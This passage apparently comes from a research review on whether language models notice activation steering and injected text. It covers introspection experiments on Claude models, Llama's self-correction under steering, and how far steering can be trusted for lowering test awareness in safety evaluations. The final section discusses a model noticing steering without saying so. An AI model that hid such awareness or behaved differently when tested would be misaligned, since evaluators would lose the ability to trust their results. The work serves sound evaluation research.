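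The two suggestive answers are therefore stronger evidence than the overall increase, but two cases can't establish a rate. Lindsey concludes that the explanation in his main prompt makes the model better at detecting injections, and that the ability may exist to a lesser degree without it. After the explanation, Opus 4.1 never claimed an injection when there was none, but it answered yes to the open question in a fifth of trials without an injection. Those answers aren't necessarily errors, because a model can have other reasons for calling a conversation unusual.

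Lindsey also asked the models what they were thinking about or what was going on in their minds. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other Claude models. Since a "bread" vector alone can produce the answer "bread" here, a model can name the concept without detecting the injection.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model could also notice steering without being asked anything about itself. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday matters, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards an unrelated topic throughout the answer. The vectors came mainly from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations down into features, much as transcoders do for MLPs. The researchers set each vector's strength so that the models' first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

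In one example, McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The new attempt scored 75, but it still contained a stray mention of a law of optics. They call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the model recovers on its own while the steering vector is still active.

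Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in about half of those cases, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, stayed below 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Vectors made by contrasting Wikipedia texts led to a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so a model that quietly drifted back to the question would not have counted.

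Steering clearly causes the restarts, but the model could be reacting either to the injected state or to its own strange text. To distinguish these, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model with the beginnings of steered answers, without steering it. The unsteered model started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. The unsteered model's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model.

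So the odd text is enough to trigger a restart, and the injection seems to make one less likely. The restarts therefore fail Lindsey's criterion of internality, which excludes anything a model can infer from its own output. They also don't count as detection of an intervention, because a model that writes "I made a mistake" is reporting an ordinary error and doesn't mention an outside influence.

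The features involved support the same conclusion. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 of them by comparing the model's activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with answers to other questions. None of this text came from a steered model, so the comparison selected features that respond to whether an answer fits its question. When the researchers set these features to zero during steering, the share of answers with restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Setting random features of similar activity to zero didn't reduce recovery.

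The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. Once it has written a sentence or two on the right topic, those sentences alone might keep it there. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model a relevant passage of the same length, written without steering, and let it continue. They scored relevance in three conditions across 447 episodes.

| Text written under steering | Relevance score |
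|---|---|
| No relevant passage to begin with | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a relevant passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

The relevant passage accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may give it a stronger context than a generic passage does, correcting itself may activate other mechanisms, or the model may use the injected vector as information about what to suppress. Only the last explanation would mean that the model uses the injection itself.

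Selection could also contribute to the gap. If the 447 episodes include only successful recoveries, as their name suggests, then the text in the last row was selected for success, while the continuations in the middle row were not filtered. Rerunning each episode several times from the moment of the restart and scoring every run would show how much of the gap remains.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered more often when the prompt told it to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this warning, it started again in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%. The warning made the model restart more often, but about the same share of restarts succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the prompt may only encourage phrases such as "wait", without drawing on any existing ability to monitor the answer.

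### Text and vectors side by side

The table compares the two channels, with and without a question or warning that draws the model's attention to possible interference.

| Question | Text, no warning | Text, asked or warned | Vector, no warning | Vector, asked or warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rare: about 2% of explanations mention manipulation | Common in recent models, often with many false positives | Not tested directly; restarts mention only a mistake | Opus 4.1 detects and names about 20%, with no false positives in 100 trials |
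| Identification | Most models' explanations cite the false claim | Not tested separately | Not tested | Usually less frequent than detection |
| Source attribution | Style can outweigh the tags, judging by activations | Poor in open models given the "gaslight" prompt | Not tested | Poor in open models; not tested in Claude |
| Resistance | Varies widely between models | Not tested with detection and task in the same run | 3.8% recovery in Llama 3.3 70B, under 1% in four smaller models | 14.8% recovery in Llama 3.3 70B |

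The percentages in a row aren't directly comparable because they depend on how strong the vector is or how believable the text is. A clumsier snippet would probably have drawn more objections. A fairer comparison would use the same task and content for both channels. For instance, an experimenter could use a snippet to make one group of models distrust an ingredient and a vector to make another group distrust it, adjust both until the rankings shift equally, and compare how often each group's explanations mention outside influence.

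### Steering in safety evaluations

Evaluators who steer a model to make it less aware of being tested, as Hua and colleagues do, depend on the results in the column for vectors without a warning. They need to assume only that the model doesn't act on anything it notices, not that it can't notice the vector. The model may carry a readable trace of the vector, provided that the trace doesn't make it suspicious or change its behaviour.

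The restarts in Llama give little reason to doubt this weaker assumption. They depend on text that has visibly gone off topic, whereas a vector that lowers suspicion should leave the model writing a normal answer, with nothing to correct. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also didn't count the response to their misalignment vector as detection. But neither experiment used a vector for test awareness, and McKenzie and colleagues list steering of evaluation-aware behaviour as an open question.

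There is also some evidence against the assumption. Making a model less aware of a test means steering it away from a concept, and Opus 4.1 detected reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones when they were strong enough. A steered model may also notice something odd without mentioning it. In the ranking task, models almost never objected on their own to a snippet that they called fake when asked. An evaluator who checks only the answers for signs of suspicion could wrongly conclude that the model noticed nothing.

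To check whether a model noticed the steering, the evaluator would have to ask it. Asking after the test would keep the question from influencing the behaviour under study, and asking unsteered models as well would give a false positive rate. Repeating the test with an unrelated vector that disturbs the model equally would show whether a change in behaviour comes from the lowered suspicion or from the disturbance.
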